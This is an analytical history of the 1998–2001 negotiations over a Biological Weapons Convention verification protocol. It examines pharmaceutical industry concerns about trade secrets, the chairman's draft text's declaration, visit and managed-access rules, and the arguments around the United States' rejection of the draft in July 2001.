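Dando thought the likely burden on the industry was small. The surveys available by 1998 suggested that each developed country would have to declare tens of facilities rather than hundreds. Dando assumed an organization that carried out about 100 visits and investigations a year worldwide. Excluding visits to biodefense sites, there would be about 80, or one per country every two years. A team would have at most four or six people and normally stay no more than 48 hours. It could take part in sampling only if the plant offered.

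Dando's average understates how many visits the United States could expect, because it had the world's largest drug industry. The Pentagon later proposed a ceiling of 20 visits per country in five years, eight times that average. Four visits a year would still be a light load for the industry as a whole. But the industry objected mainly to the damage that one bad visit could do to one company, and infrequent visits would reduce that risk without removing it.

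Dando also interviewed scientists in American industry. They knew little about the negotiations but supported stronger measures against biological weapons, especially measures that built on the regulations they already worked under. Dando concluded that factors other than trade secrets had strongly influenced the industry's leaders. The paper does not name these factors or give the number of interviews, so this evidence is tentative. The scientists' views do fit the Stimson Center's later experience with industry scientists, who were more open to inspections than PhRMA was.

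### European and Japanese companies

Companies elsewhere had similar worries. *The BWC and Industry*, an article from the Indian defense research institute IDSA, lists position papers that two European associations issued in 1998, one representing drug companies and the other the wider biotechnology industry. According to the article, the national and regional drug associations of the 1990s accepted that a protocol could reduce the threat from biological weapons, but argued that regular visits could expose sensitive information and harm a company that had done nothing wrong. In July 2001 European, American and Japanese associations published a joint position.

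Their governments reached different conclusions. Most European governments, led by Britain, supported random visits, and Britain used its presidency of the European Union to discuss the protocol with companies in Brussels in May 1998. Japan and the United States opposed them. Industry opposition alone therefore did not decide a government's policy. The American companies were larger and had more to lose, which may explain some of the difference. Another likely reason is that the drug industry's preferences matched those of the Pentagon, which had by far the largest biodefense program in the world to protect.

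### Congress asks for trials

In November 1999, Congress took up the industry's concerns in the Foreign Relations Authorization Act for fiscal years 2000 and 2001. The act described the biotechnology and drug industries as "a national asset" and recognized that a single bacterial strain could represent a large part of a company's investment. Losing one during an inspection could cost billions of dollars. The act called for trial investigations and visits at industrial sites, during and after the negotiations, to make sure the procedures would protect companies and national security.

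The Commerce Department looked for a company to volunteer. Majak told the House subcommittee that the department had nearly secured a private site a few weeks earlier, but the owner sold the plant and the new owners were less willing. He admitted that there would probably be no results in time for the November session in Geneva.

A trial visit eventually took place at a government-owned facility, where the host had to give access while protecting confidential business information. Brown reported that the visitors learned only limited proprietary information but became more concerned about the areas they could not enter, even though the host had offered them alternatives. The industry had treated the loss of secrets and the loss of reputation as separate risks. This visit suggests that protecting a company's secrets can increase the risk to its reputation, because visitors become suspicious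 of areas closed to them. One visit to a government site cannot show how often this would happen at a drug company, which was the reason for wanting trials there.

### The joint paper of August 2000

By 2000 PhRMA was also negotiating with its critics. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research and advocacy group, had a working group that favored a strong protocol. Members of the two organizations together wrote *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, August 2000), which describes what they agreed on. The industry's side included Woollett and employees of the drug companies Merck and Glaxo Wellcome.

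FAS and the drug industry both supported challenge investigations and annual declarations of facilities that could serve either peaceful or hostile purposes, though they disagreed on some details. They also agreed that managed access should apply to everything inspectors did on site. They disagreed about transparency and clarification visits, which FAS considered essential to an effective protocol. The industry did not believe the visits' value outweighed the risk to proprietary information and companies' reputations.

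Most of the paper is about a problem that both sides thought they could solve, which was how American law should protect a company when inspectors arrived. The authors wanted Congress to write several rules into the legislation that would put the protocol into effect:

- The protocol should clearly define the rights and limits of managed access, and American law should support them.
- At private sites, the site's managers would decide what inspectors could see, in keeping with the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches. The government would not make these decisions for them.
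- Companies would help prepare the declarations that concerned them, and both the company and the government would approve each one before it went abroad. A procedure for settling disagreements would be in place beforehand.
- The government would publish the names of proposed inspectors and consider the industry's comments on them.
- The definition of confidential business information would follow ordinary commercial contracts, which exclude facts that are already public, that the inspectors already knew, or that they rightfully obtained elsewhere. Everyone taking part in a visit would be bound by a confidentiality agreement on these terms.

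Congress could have enacted most of these rules without the United States asking other governments to change the draft. Klotz and colleagues suggested passing the legislation before ratification to ease the industry's concerns. The rule about managers had the same weakness as PhRMA's White Paper, because other countries could copy it.

The paper is the best evidence that the industry did not oppose a protocol in principle. In it, PhRMA's own staff publicly endorsed, in detail, a treaty with declarations and investigations on American soil. But the paper said only that better protections would "promote further industry support". The industry still objected to visits, and FAS would not accept a protocol without them.

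### The hearing of September 2000

PhRMA declined to appear at the House hearing a month later. Shays, the subcommittee's chairman, regretted the industry's "timidity" and had to ask Majak to explain its position. Majak listed PhRMA's main points and said the government agreed with nearly all of them, including the green-light rule and the rejection of routine or random visits. Mahley added that the American delegation wanted to keep confidential business information out of declarations altogether, and that this position had fairly wide support in Geneva.

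The government also had some reassuring evidence from the chemical industry. Jack Brock of the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, had contacted seven American companies that had been inspected under the Chemical Weapons Convention. All seven believed they had protected their proprietary information, and none reported bad publicity. The reported costs ranged from about $6,000 to $107,000. Commerce Department staff had attended the inspections and helped companies deflect questions that went beyond the treaty, for example by offering records of what went through a pipe instead of access to the pipe. Brock stressed that the sample was very small, and Majak did not think the chemical treaty could simply be copied.

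Susan Koch of the Defense Department testified mostly about the Pentagon's own secrets, both in biodefense and in unrelated work at the same sites. Mahley gave the example of a contractor whose progress on a sensitive detector the United States would not want to disclose. The Pentagon planned to spend well over $5 billion on chemical and biological defense between fiscal years 2002 and 2007.

In a written statement that the State Department published in Washington File's *DOD Official on Status of Biological Weapons Convention* (2000), Koch explained how the United States hoped to limit the exposure. A biodefense site would have to be declared only if it did more than a set amount of certain kinds of work, such as research on how pathogens cause disease. A separate minimum requirement would cover the small programs of countries that worried Washington. Over five years, no country would receive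 more than 20 visits that weren't prompted by an accusation, and no facility more than two.

These proposals are hard to reconcile with Majak's statement that the government rejected routine visits. Koch described visits to increase transparency and familiarize the new organization's staff with a country's laboratories, which sounds close to what the Europeans wanted. Koch's visits might have been voluntary, but neither official explained how they differed from routine visits. The industry had reason to wonder how firm the American position was.

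Koch was nevertheless confident that the American proposals would protect national security secrets at least as well as the Chemical Weapons Convention did, and at lower cost. Mahley wrote that managed access could prevent the loss of both commercial and security secrets while still letting legitimate sites show that they were harmless. This was the government's view ten months before it rejected the protocol on the ground that the agreement would put those secrets at risk. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because Koch and Mahley were defending the American proposals, and other governments had not accepted all of them.

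Neither Koch nor Mahley claimed the protocol would reliably catch cheats. Mahley said it would make things harder for a government that wanted biological weapons. When Shays summed this up as "it won't do much, but it's better than nothing", Mahley nodded. Such a modest benefit could justify only small drawbacks, and both officials ruled out any weakening of export controls.

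## What the 2001 draft required and how it protected secrets

By early 2001 the Ad Hoc Group had spent more than three years on one working draft, the "rolling text", in which square brackets marked the disputed passages. In February several delegations, including South Africa and the European Union, asked the chairman, Tibor Tóth, for a complete text. He circulated one on March 30 that replaced the brackets with compromises. It included much of what PhRMA and the American agencies had requested to protect secrets. But it kept visits to plants that nobody had accused of a violation, and PhRMA had opposed such visits since 1996.

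The UN's *Protocol to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production* (2001) is 210 pages long. It would have created an organization of about 250 people under an Executive Council of 51 member states, according to Brugger's *Executive Summary of the Chairman's Text*, an Arms Control Association guide. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) compared the draft with the rolling text article by article in *The Composite Protocol Text*. They wanted a protocol and approved of nearly every compromise, but their account of the rules agrees with Brugger's.

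### What each country had to report

Under Article 4, a country would first report on its past. It would describe any offensive program between 1946 and the date it joined the BWC, and any biodefense program in the ten years before the protocol took effect. After that it would file a declaration by April 30 each year, covering four main kinds of work:

- Biodefense. Every country would summarize the aims and research of its whole program. Only larger facilities would file full declarations, and the draft limited how many a country had to declare.
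- High-containment laboratories. Countries would declare every maximum-containment laboratory, the type built for the most dangerous pathogens. Laboratories one level down counted only if they had more than 100 square meters of working area and had also made vaccines or certain other products, or genetically modified an agent on the protocol's list.
- Listed agents. Annex A listed human, animal and plant pathogens and toxins. Work with them required a declaration only if it involved certain production equipment, certain kinds of genetic engineering, or turning the agent into an aerosol.
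- Production. Vaccine plants would file declarations under specified conditions, as would some makers of microorganisms and of living pest-control agents. Companies selling other microbial products, such as antibiotics, would provide only general information.

Under Article 3, a declared biodefense facility would also report the total amount of agents and toxins it had held during the year and the most it had held at any one time. It would give both figures as ranges, such as "up to 10 grams" or "10 to 50 grams", and would combine all its materials so the figures would not reveal how much it had of any one agent.

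These rules would have covered few sites. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, cite mid-1990s surveys, based on earlier criteria, that found 30 to 50 such sites in Canada, 40 in Italy and 50 in the five Nordic countries. They considered the small number a strength because the negotiators had picked the most relevant sites. At the House Committee on Government Reform hearing in July 2001, Edward Lacey of the State Department called it a weakness because most sites that could make weapons would not be listed. Both descriptions are accurate, since a list of every brewery and university laboratory would be useless, but a short list leaves a violator plenty of places to work.

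The largest exemption covered drug and antibiotic plants, which would receive no transparency visits until at least the protocol's first review conference, due within five years. Antibiotic makers run some of the largest fermenters in industry, so these plants had considerable potential for misuse. Mahley personally opposed exempting drug companies, but told the hearing that doing so would probably make little difference at the time. Mahley also thought no country could exempt all its biodefense facilities and still expect others to consider it transparent.

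### Choosing sites for visits

Article 6 limited the organization to 120 visits a year worldwide. Between 60 and 90 would be transparency visits, and between 6 and 30 would be assistance visits, which a government requests for help with its declarations or other technical matters. Clarification visits would count toward the same total.

The organization would select sites for transparency visits at random, and a country's chance of being chosen would rise with the number of sites it declared. No country could receive more than seven of these visits a year, and no site more than three in five years. Every country that declared a site would receive at least two visits in five years.

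Pearson and colleagues assumed that countries would declare about 2,500 sites. At the maximum of 90 transparency visits a year, each site would be visited about once every 28 years on average. The limits would spread the visits unevenly, however. A country with only one declared site would receive at least two visits in five years. A country with about 200 sites would reach the ceiling of seven visits a year, and each further site it declared would reduce the chance of a visit to any of the others. The ceiling therefore favored countries with many sites, above all the United States. Pearson and colleagues estimated that perhaps four of the seven visits would go to industry, compared with the roughly 22,000 inspections a year that the Food and Drug Administration was carrying out.

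### Clarifications and investigations

If a declaration seemed wrong or incomplete, another government or the organization's director-general could ask about it. The procedure in Articles 6 and 8 began with letters and a meeting. If these did not settle the question, the director-general could suggest that the country offer a clarification visit. If the country made no offer within 21 days, the Executive Council could vote to impose a visit, with seven days' notice. So a company could not face a compulsory clarification visit until its government had had several chances to explain.

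Article 9 covered accusations of breaking the BWC. Tóth used the green-light rule for some investigations and the red-light rule for others. The table shows how many votes each rule would require if all 51 members voted.

| What the accuser wants investigated | Rule | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| A particular facility | Green light, simple majority | 26 to approve |
| Alleged use of weapons on the accuser's own territory | Red light, three quarters | 39 to stop |
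| Alleged use on another country's territory | Red light, simple majority | 26 to stop |
| A suspicious outbreak on the accuser's own territory | Red light, two thirds | 34 to stop |
| A suspicious outbreak on another country's territory | Green light, simple majority | 26 to approve |

The rules were strictest where an investigation could expose the most secrets. A country that believed it had been attacked could bring inspectors onto its own soil almost automatically. To send them into another country's laboratory or factory, it needed a majority of the council. The council could also penalize a government that abused the procedure, for example by suspending its right to request investigations.

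A facility investigation could involve up to 25 inspectors for as long as 84 hours. The accused country would get at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrived and would have to give the team access to the facility within 108 hours (four and a half days) of that notice. A plant can clean its tanks in far less time than that.

### The protections for secrets

Article 1 gave every country the right to protect commercial and national security information, but prohibited using this right to hide a violation. The other protections depended on whether the inspectors came for a visit or an investigation.

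The draft gave the host control over nearly every part of a transparency visit. The host would know the site and the team's arrival time 14 days in advance. The team could have at most four members, who would normally bring only instant cameras, voice recorders, computers and protective equipment. The host's staff would operate the cameras and decide whether the team could use the other equipment. The team could not take samples. The host had to give the team enough access to do its job, but it would decide how much of the facility and its records the team saw, and it would receive copies of all the information the team collected. The same protections applied to clarification visits.

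Inspectors had a stronger claim to access in an investigation, but they had to follow managed access rules. They would start with the least intrusive methods and negotiate with the host over what they could see. The host could cover equipment, limit the time spent in a room, keep documents on site and refuse sampling at a facility. It also had "the right to make the final decision" on access. In return, it had to try to answer the inspectors' concern in some other way.

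Article 11 and Annex C set the rules for keeping what the organization learned confidential. Pearson and colleagues report that the negotiators had already agreed on the whole annex except for one paragraph, which required observers at an investigation, and the governments that sent them, to protect any secrets they learned. Tóth kept that paragraph. By 2001, the negotiators had almost no disagreements about how the organization should handle confidential information, but they still disagreed about how much it should be allowed to collect.

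Tóth left out the rolling text's language about waiving the legal immunity of the organization and its director-general, so a company that lost a trade secret through the organization would presumably have had trouble suing it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no waiver provision either, and Pearson and colleagues thought that including one would express distrust of the organization before it had begun work.

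### A visit to a vaccine plant

Vaccine plants are a good test of these protections because they handle dangerous organisms, own valuable ones, and lacked the exemption that other drug plants had. Suppose the organization draws the name of a company that makes a vaccine from a listed agent.

A company would first have risked exposing information before any visit, because every member government could have read its declaration. The 1998 draft that Dando examined would have required companies to report mostly their name, location, owner and some facts about the declared activity. From this, a competitor could have confirmed that the plant existed and learned roughly what type of work it did, which the company's license and advertising probably already revealed.

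The visitors arrive two weeks after the notice and walk through the plant. The number and size of the tanks, the purification and drying equipment, and the ventilation could together show an experienced engineer how the company makes the vaccine and roughly how much it could produce. An empty but fully equipped room might suggest that the company was planning a new product. The company can hide some of this by covering equipment, closing the room or choosing the route. It cannot easily disguise the size of a building or the general order of the production line, which an engineer could remember without a photograph.

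Records carry a greater risk. Suppose the plant used 50,000 liters of growth medium last year and sold 10 million doses, and the sales figure is public. A visitor who learns how much medium the plant used can calculate a yield of about 200 doses per liter, which would tell a competitor how efficient the process is. But inspectors want to make the same calculation, because a plant that used enough medium for 50 million doses and sold 10 million would have to explain the difference. Inspectors in Iraq had used the same method. The company could show visitors that its purchases fell within a normal range for its output, without giving the exact figure. This would hide the yield fairly well, but also a small diversion.

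The company's most valuable secret, the organism, would be fairly safe. Without sampling, the visitors would have no lawful way to remove it, although a team member might still try to smuggle out a trace. When the visitors left, the company would have copies of everything they had recorded. The main remaining risk would be what they remembered, which only the confidentiality rules would cover.

A competent visitor could therefore probably learn the plant's approximate capacity and method, and perhaps something about its plans. A company would prefer to keep these private, but revealing them is much less serious than revealing the organism or the recipe for its growth medium. Practice visits support this estimate. Pearson and colleagues list 11 that governments reported between 1996 and 2000, including visits to vaccine and serum plants in a British-Brazilian trial and in Iran, and to industrial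 or pharmaceutical sites in Austria, Germany and Switzerland. They concluded that visits under the draft's rules posed minimal risk to secrets. The number and variety of the trials make this conclusion more convincing than the four British inspections alone would. However, the reports came from the governments that held the trials, and a company might not notice that a visitor had worked out its yield.

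The protections would do less for the company's reputation if the visitors left with doubts. Because plants would be selected at random, a visit would not imply suspicion. But four people who had seen only part of a plant in two days might have questions, and the company would have to choose between answering them and keeping its figures secret.

### Mahley's argument about combined declarations

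The second example involves no inspectors. At the July 2001 hearing, Representative John Tierney asked Mahley whether the draft could still give a hostile government a guide to American weaknesses, despite its protections. Mahley said it could, and explained how.

The argument depends on combining two declarations that are harmless separately. One identifies a site as part of the biodefense program, and the other reports that the site works with certain listed agents. Matching the two by location shows which agents the United States is preparing to defend against. An attacker could then choose a different agent, assuming American troops would have no vaccine or detector for it.

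Managed access cannot protect information that a country has to put in the forms. A country could avoid the problem only if the forms required less, and in some respects they did. Work with a listed agent required a declaration only if it involved particular kinds of production, genetic engineering or aerosols. A laboratory testing a vaccine or detector by other methods might not have to declare the agent. Smaller biodefense facilities would not file full declarations, and the biodefense declarations gave combined quantities for all agents. An attacker who compiled a list from the declarations would therefore have an incomplete record of American defenses, and could easily mistake a protected agent for an unprotected one.

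The last step of the argument is also weaker than it looks. Masks, air filters and some antibiotics work against many agents, so a country is not left defenseless against an agent just because it has not researched it. The listed-agent declarations would not include an agent outside Annex A, whether or not the United States was working on it. Pearson and colleagues wrote that the United States already published more about its biodefense program than any other country did, and they denied that the draft required any government to disclose vulnerabilities.

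Mahley had a good reply to part of this. He said the program was "dynamic", so nobody could predict what future declarations would reveal. The declarations were annual, and a change from one year to the next can be more informative than the list itself. A foreign intelligence service might conclude that Washington had learned of a new threat if a site added an agent, or that a project had failed if it dropped one. The biodefense forms also took their agent list from Annex A, which makes it harder to be sure that the forms would disclose nothing.

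The risk to secrets was real but narrow. Mahley acknowledged that the draft had removed "some of the most obvious traps" and could not think of a second example when Tierney asked for one, though a classified review may have contained others. Negotiators could have reduced the remaining risk by changing the forms, for example by letting biodefense sites report listed agents in broad groups, but that would have made it harder for other governments to notice a program preparing an attack.

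### What PhRMA and Washington got

The table compares the draft with the main American requests.

| Request | Who made it | Result in the chairman's text |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections only after an accusation | PhRMA | Not met, though drug and antibiotic plants were exempt from transparency visits at first |
| No random visits | White House, 1998 | Not met |
| At most 20 visits per country and two per site in five years, without an accusation | Pentagon, 2000 | Not met: up to 35 transparency visits per country and three per site |
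| Three quarters of the council to approve an investigation | PhRMA | Not met: a simple majority for facilities |
| Simple majority to approve an investigation | White House, 1998 | Met for facilities, but not for alleged use of weapons |
| A legitimate case before any clarification visit | PhRMA | Partly met through letters, a meeting and a council vote |
| No compulsory sampling at biological plants | Commerce Department | Met for visits and facility investigations |
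| The company to have the final say on what is proprietary | PhRMA | Partly met: the host country had the final say on access |
| Full declarations only from larger biodefense sites | Pentagon | Met |
| Confidential business information kept out of declarations | American delegation | Largely met |
| Time to prepare a site | Pentagon | Met: 14 days for transparency visits, seven for clarification visits and up to 108 hours for facility investigations |

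The United States and the drug industry came closest to getting what they wanted on how visits would be conducted, and were furthest from it on whether inspectors could come at all. Under the draft, a vaccine company could expect a visit eventually, even if decades passed first.

The difference on the number of visits was small, and governments routinely compromise on larger gaps. PhRMA objected to the visits in principle, so no number would have satisfied it.

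The draft gave the country the final say on access, because only countries sign treaties. American law could have passed that decision on to the company, as PhRMA and the Federation of American Scientists had proposed in August 2000. When Tierney asked what more the United States wanted to protect companies, Mahley said that the existing protections should be mandatory and apply to everything inspectors did on site. He was asking to extend Tóth's rules, which suggests that the rules themselves were acceptable.

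Apart from the question of secrecy, Washington had refused to weaken export controls. The draft did not require countries to give them up, and Mahley said the United States could support the first four sections of Article 7, which dealt with transfers of sensitive goods. He objected to the fifth, which he described as a plan to consider banning exports of all biological materials to countries outside the protocol. Pearson and colleagues describe it more narrowly, as a review of whether to restrict four kinds of dual-use goods. Under either description, the dispute was about a decision that members would not make for years.

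### What the protections would hide

Every protection in the draft would help a violator as well as an honest company. Two weeks' notice would give a company time to cover its trade secrets, but a weapons plant could use that time to clean its tanks. The ban on sampling would keep valuable organisms from competitors, but it would also prevent inspectors from collecting anthrax bacteria to test. The exemption for small biodefense sites would protect sensitive research, but a government could put an illegal project in one of them.

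People on both sides of the debate recognized this weakness. Leonard, a supporter of the protocol, told the House Committee on Government Reform that the draft was less intrusive than it should be, though he still expected it to deter some governments from cheating. Lacey noted that the delay before an investigation would probably let a violator remove the evidence.

Lacey's government was also partly responsible for the problem. Pearson and colleagues point out that the United States had successfully argued for fewer biodefense and production sites to be declared and visited. American officials could then criticize the declarations for leaving out too much. The criticism was still correct, but Washington could not have had both the protections it wanted and the verification it said was missing.

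The draft required the host to offer another explanation whenever it withheld something. This would work only if inspectors could tell a good explanation from a poor one. For example, if the vaccine plant disclosed its purchase records as a range that concealed the company's yield, inspectors could rule out a large discrepancy but not a small one. A small discrepancy could matter for a biological arsenal, though it might not for a chemical one.

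John Bolton, the under secretary of state for arms control, went further in November 2001, charging that the draft would have given violators a "safe harbor" by certifying them as compliant. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2002) replied in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* that a government with an illegal program would be unlikely to join, because joining would make exposure more likely. Bolton was wrong on one point, because a transparency visit would have checked whether a declaration matched a site's activities and would not have certified that a country had no weapons. A government could still have advertised an uneventful visit as proof of innocence.

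If violators did stay out, as Leonard also expected, most visits would go to countries with nothing to hide, and their companies would bear the costs. The protocol would then work mainly by drawing attention to countries that refused to join, which would require nearly every other country to join, including the United States.

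## The American review and rejection, January to August 2001

George W. Bush took office in January 2001, and in February his administration began to review its policy on the protocol. Donald Mahley, who had also led the American delegation under President Clinton, ran the review.

For five months other governments did not know what Washington would decide. Brugger reported in *U.S. BWC Protocol Policy Still Unclear With Talks Short on Time* that the Americans said little at the session that opened in late April, the first after Tibor Tóth issued the chairman's text. A Geneva official told Brugger that China and some other countries did not want to commit to the text without knowing the American position. In May the *New York Times* reported that the review team had found 38 problems and recommended rejection. Tóth went to Washington that month to meet State Department officials and White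 House staff. In June the European Parliament and the Russian foreign ministry expressed concern.

On the day of the rejection, an unnamed senior official told reporters that all the agencies agreed on 37 items that made the draft unacceptable (Kellerhals, 2001, *Proposed Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says*). The administration had classified the review, so reporters could not check how many of the items concerned secrets or how many a redraft might have fixed.

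### Lacey and Leonard on deterrence

The House subcommittee that had questioned Mahley in 2000 invited him back for June 5, 2001. The White House asked for a postponement until the review was complete, and the subcommittee heard outside experts that day. The review was still unfinished when officials appeared before the House Committee on Government Reform panel on July 10. Mahley said the draft did not balance benefit and risk well. Senior officials were still considering the political issues and whether the United States could control the risk.

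Edward Lacey, the State Department's verification official, argued that no protocol could make the BWC verifiable. The ban depends on intent, which outsiders can usually learn only from people inside a program. A weapons plant can also fit in an ordinary building, so nobody can list every place where a violation might happen, and routine inspectors can visit only listed sites. In Lacey's view, that left national intelligence to catch violators, as it had exposed the Soviet and Iraqi programs.

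This argument does not depend on secrets. Lacey also declined to say whether the draft would make other countries' work more open, and he conceded that challenge investigations could help deter cheating.

James Leonard, the former disarmament ambassador, agreed that the draft could not detect a hidden program with high confidence, but he disputed Lacey's reasons. The nuclear and chemical treaties also depend on intent and cover dual-use technology, and Leonard thought both were reasonably verifiable, although he accepted that biology was much harder. He supported the draft as a deterrent. A violator would fear even weak inspections, he argued, because a cleanup might leave traces or an employee might defect with samples. Leonard called a ban without any verification provisions "a kind of open invitation" to make biological weapons.

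Neither witness had direct evidence, because no biological inspection system had ever existed to deter a government. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons program while belonging to a treaty that had no inspectors, which fits Leonard's view. Iraq tried to hide its program from inspectors with far greater powers than the protocol would have given anyone, so a determined government may accept the risk. Leonard had conceded that verification would be weak, and Lacey had conceded that it would deter some cheating. Their remaining disagreement was over whether a modest deterrent was worth its drawbacks.

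The risk to secrets was one of the American objections to the protocol, and Mahley's testimony suggests that the commercial part of it was negotiable. He opposed exempting drug companies but thought an exemption would make little practical difference. If he was right, negotiators could have removed most of the industry's risk without losing much, but they could not have done the same for biodefense.

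Mahley said that a protocol could strike an acceptable balance, but he doubted that governments could negotiate one, because several had joined the talks mainly to undermine export controls. Leonard thought those governments would give way if the president personally showed that he wanted a protocol. He also warned the administration that offering its own ideas as a substitute for the protocol would kill those ideas "dead as a dodo".

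### The statement of July 25

The Ad Hoc Group met on July 23 for its last scheduled session before the treaty's review conference in November. On the third day, Mahley said the United States could not support the text "even with changes". Washington File's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives the full speech, which contains six main objections.

The first objection was that the draft would not help governments judge compliance. Mahley said American officials had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible, which most countries would probably refuse, and had decided that even these would not produce useful, accurate or complete information. On this view, strengthening the draft would not fix it. The British had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from their practice inspections, and Mahley did not describe the evidence for his.

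He also said that the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and that they changed often. A complete list would never be accurate. A short one would be close to a random sample, and the organization would then choose its visits at random from that list. Most visits would also go to the countries least likely to cheat. Mahley thought the negotiators had been wrong to use the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model. Companies make the ingredients of chemical weapons in a limited number of recognizable plants, so a plant missing from the declarations is suspicious in itself.

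Mahley said the United States had the most extensive biodefense program of any country in the talks and therefore the most to lose. He repeated his argument to Congress that the declarations, taken together, would reveal too much, and said the exemptions would let a violator hide work at sites it did not have to declare. He said closing the exemptions would make the risk to American secrets "truly unbearable".

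His argument about business information was more detailed than anything PhRMA had published. He said harmless-looking facts can be valuable. A plant's total capacity indicates the size of its market and its potential profit, and the arrangement of its equipment may make it efficient. A company would have to use the draft's protections constantly to hide such facts, and inspectors might still infer them. Constant use would also look like concealment, and a hostile government or a competitor could then make a false allegation. The company could refute it only at some loss to itself, and probably after the damage was done.

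The fifth objection concerned export controls. Mahley quoted demands he had heard that week, including one that all "parallel" control systems dissolve once the protocol took effect. Another delegation wanted to delete every reference to proprietary information, because only a few advanced countries cared about it. He called any weakening of existing tools against proliferation "flatly unacceptable".

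Finally, he said the text did not meet conditions the United States considered necessary for Senate approval. He did not list them because, he said, the delegates had heard them many times. He admitted that some could in theory allow abuse. He also complained about attempts to define terms in the BWC, which might narrow the ban, and to restrict investigations of disease outbreaks.

### Secrecy as a cost

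Near the start of the speech, Mahley presented the danger to security and business secrets as a separate objection from the protocol's failure to verify compliance. Reporters picked up this objection, and the Washington Post's *U.S. kills germ warfare pact* (2001) explained the rejection by citing risks to American commercial concerns and national security.

Mahley, however, weighed the risk to companies against the protocol's value, saying the United States could not accept such risks "when we can find no corresponding benefit". The unnamed official in Washington said that in cost-benefit terms the draft had "zero benefits" and three costs: harm to biodefense, loss of drug and biotechnology companies' intellectual property, and damage to export controls. If a treaty has no benefits, nobody has to show that its costs are large to justify rejecting it. Mahley did not estimate what a company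 might lose or give an example of one that had lost anything to chemical inspectors.

Two of his other objections did not depend on the protocol's value. He would not have traded export controls for any protocol, and he said that even a text with merit would be futile if the United States could not ratify it. His biodefense objection was nearly a third, because he called the risk from fuller declarations unbearable without weighing it against anything. The objection about business secrecy did depend on the protocol's value, since by the government's own reasoning a protocol that caught cheats could have justified some risk to drug companies.

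The claim of zero benefits was also an exaggeration, judging by what other officials said. Lacey had acknowledged that challenge investigations could have a deterrent effect. Mahley told reporters on July 25 that investigations of suspicious sites might have some value, though he did not think they could be effective under this draft (Washington File's *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001)). If the protocol had even a small benefit, the size of the secrecy risk mattered.

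A reporter at the same press conference asked whether lobbying by the drug industry had led to the decision. Mahley said it had not, and that all the agencies had judged whether the draft would meet American security objectives at an acceptable cost, of which the cost to the drug industry was only one component. Any government would deny that lobbyists had settled a security question, so the denial alone is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the speech and with the Pentagon's own resistance to visits in the 1990s. Mahley also said he did not expect the United States to give away more information than it received. He objected that the information it received would be useless for judging compliance.

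### The Bradford rebuttal

Pearson and colleagues published a detailed answer in August and distributed it to delegates in Geneva. Their general criticism was that Washington had used the wrong standard. Because the 1994 mandate was to strengthen the BWC, they argued, Washington should have compared the protocol with the BWC alone, which had no compulsory declarations, visits or facility investigations. This is a good reply to the claim that the protocol had no benefits, but it does not answer Lacey, who had said only that the treaty would remain unverifiable.

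They also challenged Mahley's contrast with chemical weapons. By their estimate, transparency visits would reach at most 3.6 percent of the declared biological sites each year. For 2000, the chemical inspectorate planned to inspect 8 percent of the plants making chemicals in its third and least restricted category, and about 0.1 percent of the roughly 5,500 other organic chemical plants. The chemical treaty therefore also relied on inspecting a small share of these plants. But in the same figures, the planned rates were 70 percent for the most dangerous category and 38 percent for the next, so Mahley's contrast was correct for the plants that matter most.

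Pearson and colleagues' weakest reply on biodefense cites Article 13 of the draft, which protected every country's right to do defensive research. Mahley had complained about disclosure, and a country can have the right to do research and still be required to disclose it. They also noted that no other country with a biodefense program had called the draft harmful. That carries some weight, although the others had smaller programs and less to expose. The United States already published so much about its program that the draft would have exposed less new information. But a government that publishes voluntarily can decide each year what to leave out, and a treaty would have taken away some of that choice.

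The best reply to Mahley was that American negotiators had requested the very exemptions he now criticized, though this does not remove the conflict between openness and secrecy. His strongest language also applied to declarations much fuller than the ones in the draft. About the draft itself, he said only that the protection was insufficient and that some provisions, which he did not name, would harm legitimate security work. The rebuttal narrows the biodefense claim to the risk from combined declarations but does not eliminate it.

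The replies on business secrets are stronger. Pearson and colleagues cited the practice visits that several governments had reported, and quoted Mahley's testimony of September 2000. He had said that the United States had not lost any sensitive information through chemical inspections, and that he was confident of achieving "an equal level of protection" in biology before any protocol took effect. Other governments had not accepted every American proposal since then, but he should still have explained to them why he now called the safeguards insufficient, and the speech contains no such explanation.

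Two of the replies on business are less convincing. The draft did have more safeguards than the Chemical Weapons Convention, but biological facilities have secrets that are harder to hide, so the extra safeguards would not necessarily give equal protection. The comparison with thousands of Food and Drug Administration inspections shows that the extra work would be light, but not that foreign visitors would keep what they learned secret.

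The administration's own witnesses had already given reasons to worry less about false allegations. Lacey told the July hearing that the draft's protections would be enough to guard the United States against frivolous inspections. Mahley recalled that when Cuba accused the United States in 1997 of attacking it with a crop pest, the other treaty members believed the American rebuttal, though he thought a single company would find it harder to clear its name. Pearson and colleagues added that the chemical treaty had produced no sign of the misdirected attention Mahley feared.

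They did not address his subtler point, that a company could look guilty by using protections it was entitled to use. The American trial visit at a government site had already produced this effect. They also did not rule out that visitors could infer a plant's capacity, though losing that information would be much less serious than losing an organism.

On July 28 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, wrongly told CNN that the draft would let Libyan and Iraqi inspectors into American drug companies. Pearson and colleagues pointed out that the draft provided for no national inspectors. Mahley had corrected the subcommittee's chairman on the same point at the July hearing, explaining that international civil servants would carry out the inspections.

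Mahley had insisted that the American objections were old. Pearson and colleagues checked this against the record and found that the United States had submitted 16 of more than 450 working papers, compared with 44 from Britain and 78 from South Africa. They saw no sign in these papers that the United States rejected the whole approach. In July 1998 it had joined 28 other countries in calling for declarations, visits and investigations. The small number of papers probably reflects the deadlock among federal agencies rather than satisfaction with the draft. Still, the other governments had spent years negotiating with a delegation that seemed to accept the basic design.

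### The other governments

More than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states had spoken in favor of finishing the protocol on the basis of Tóth's text before Mahley took the floor, according to Pearson's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (2001). Brazil spoke for 36 countries, and Belgium spoke for the 28 countries of the European Union and its associates. Russia, China, India, Iran and Japan also wanted to finish the protocol.

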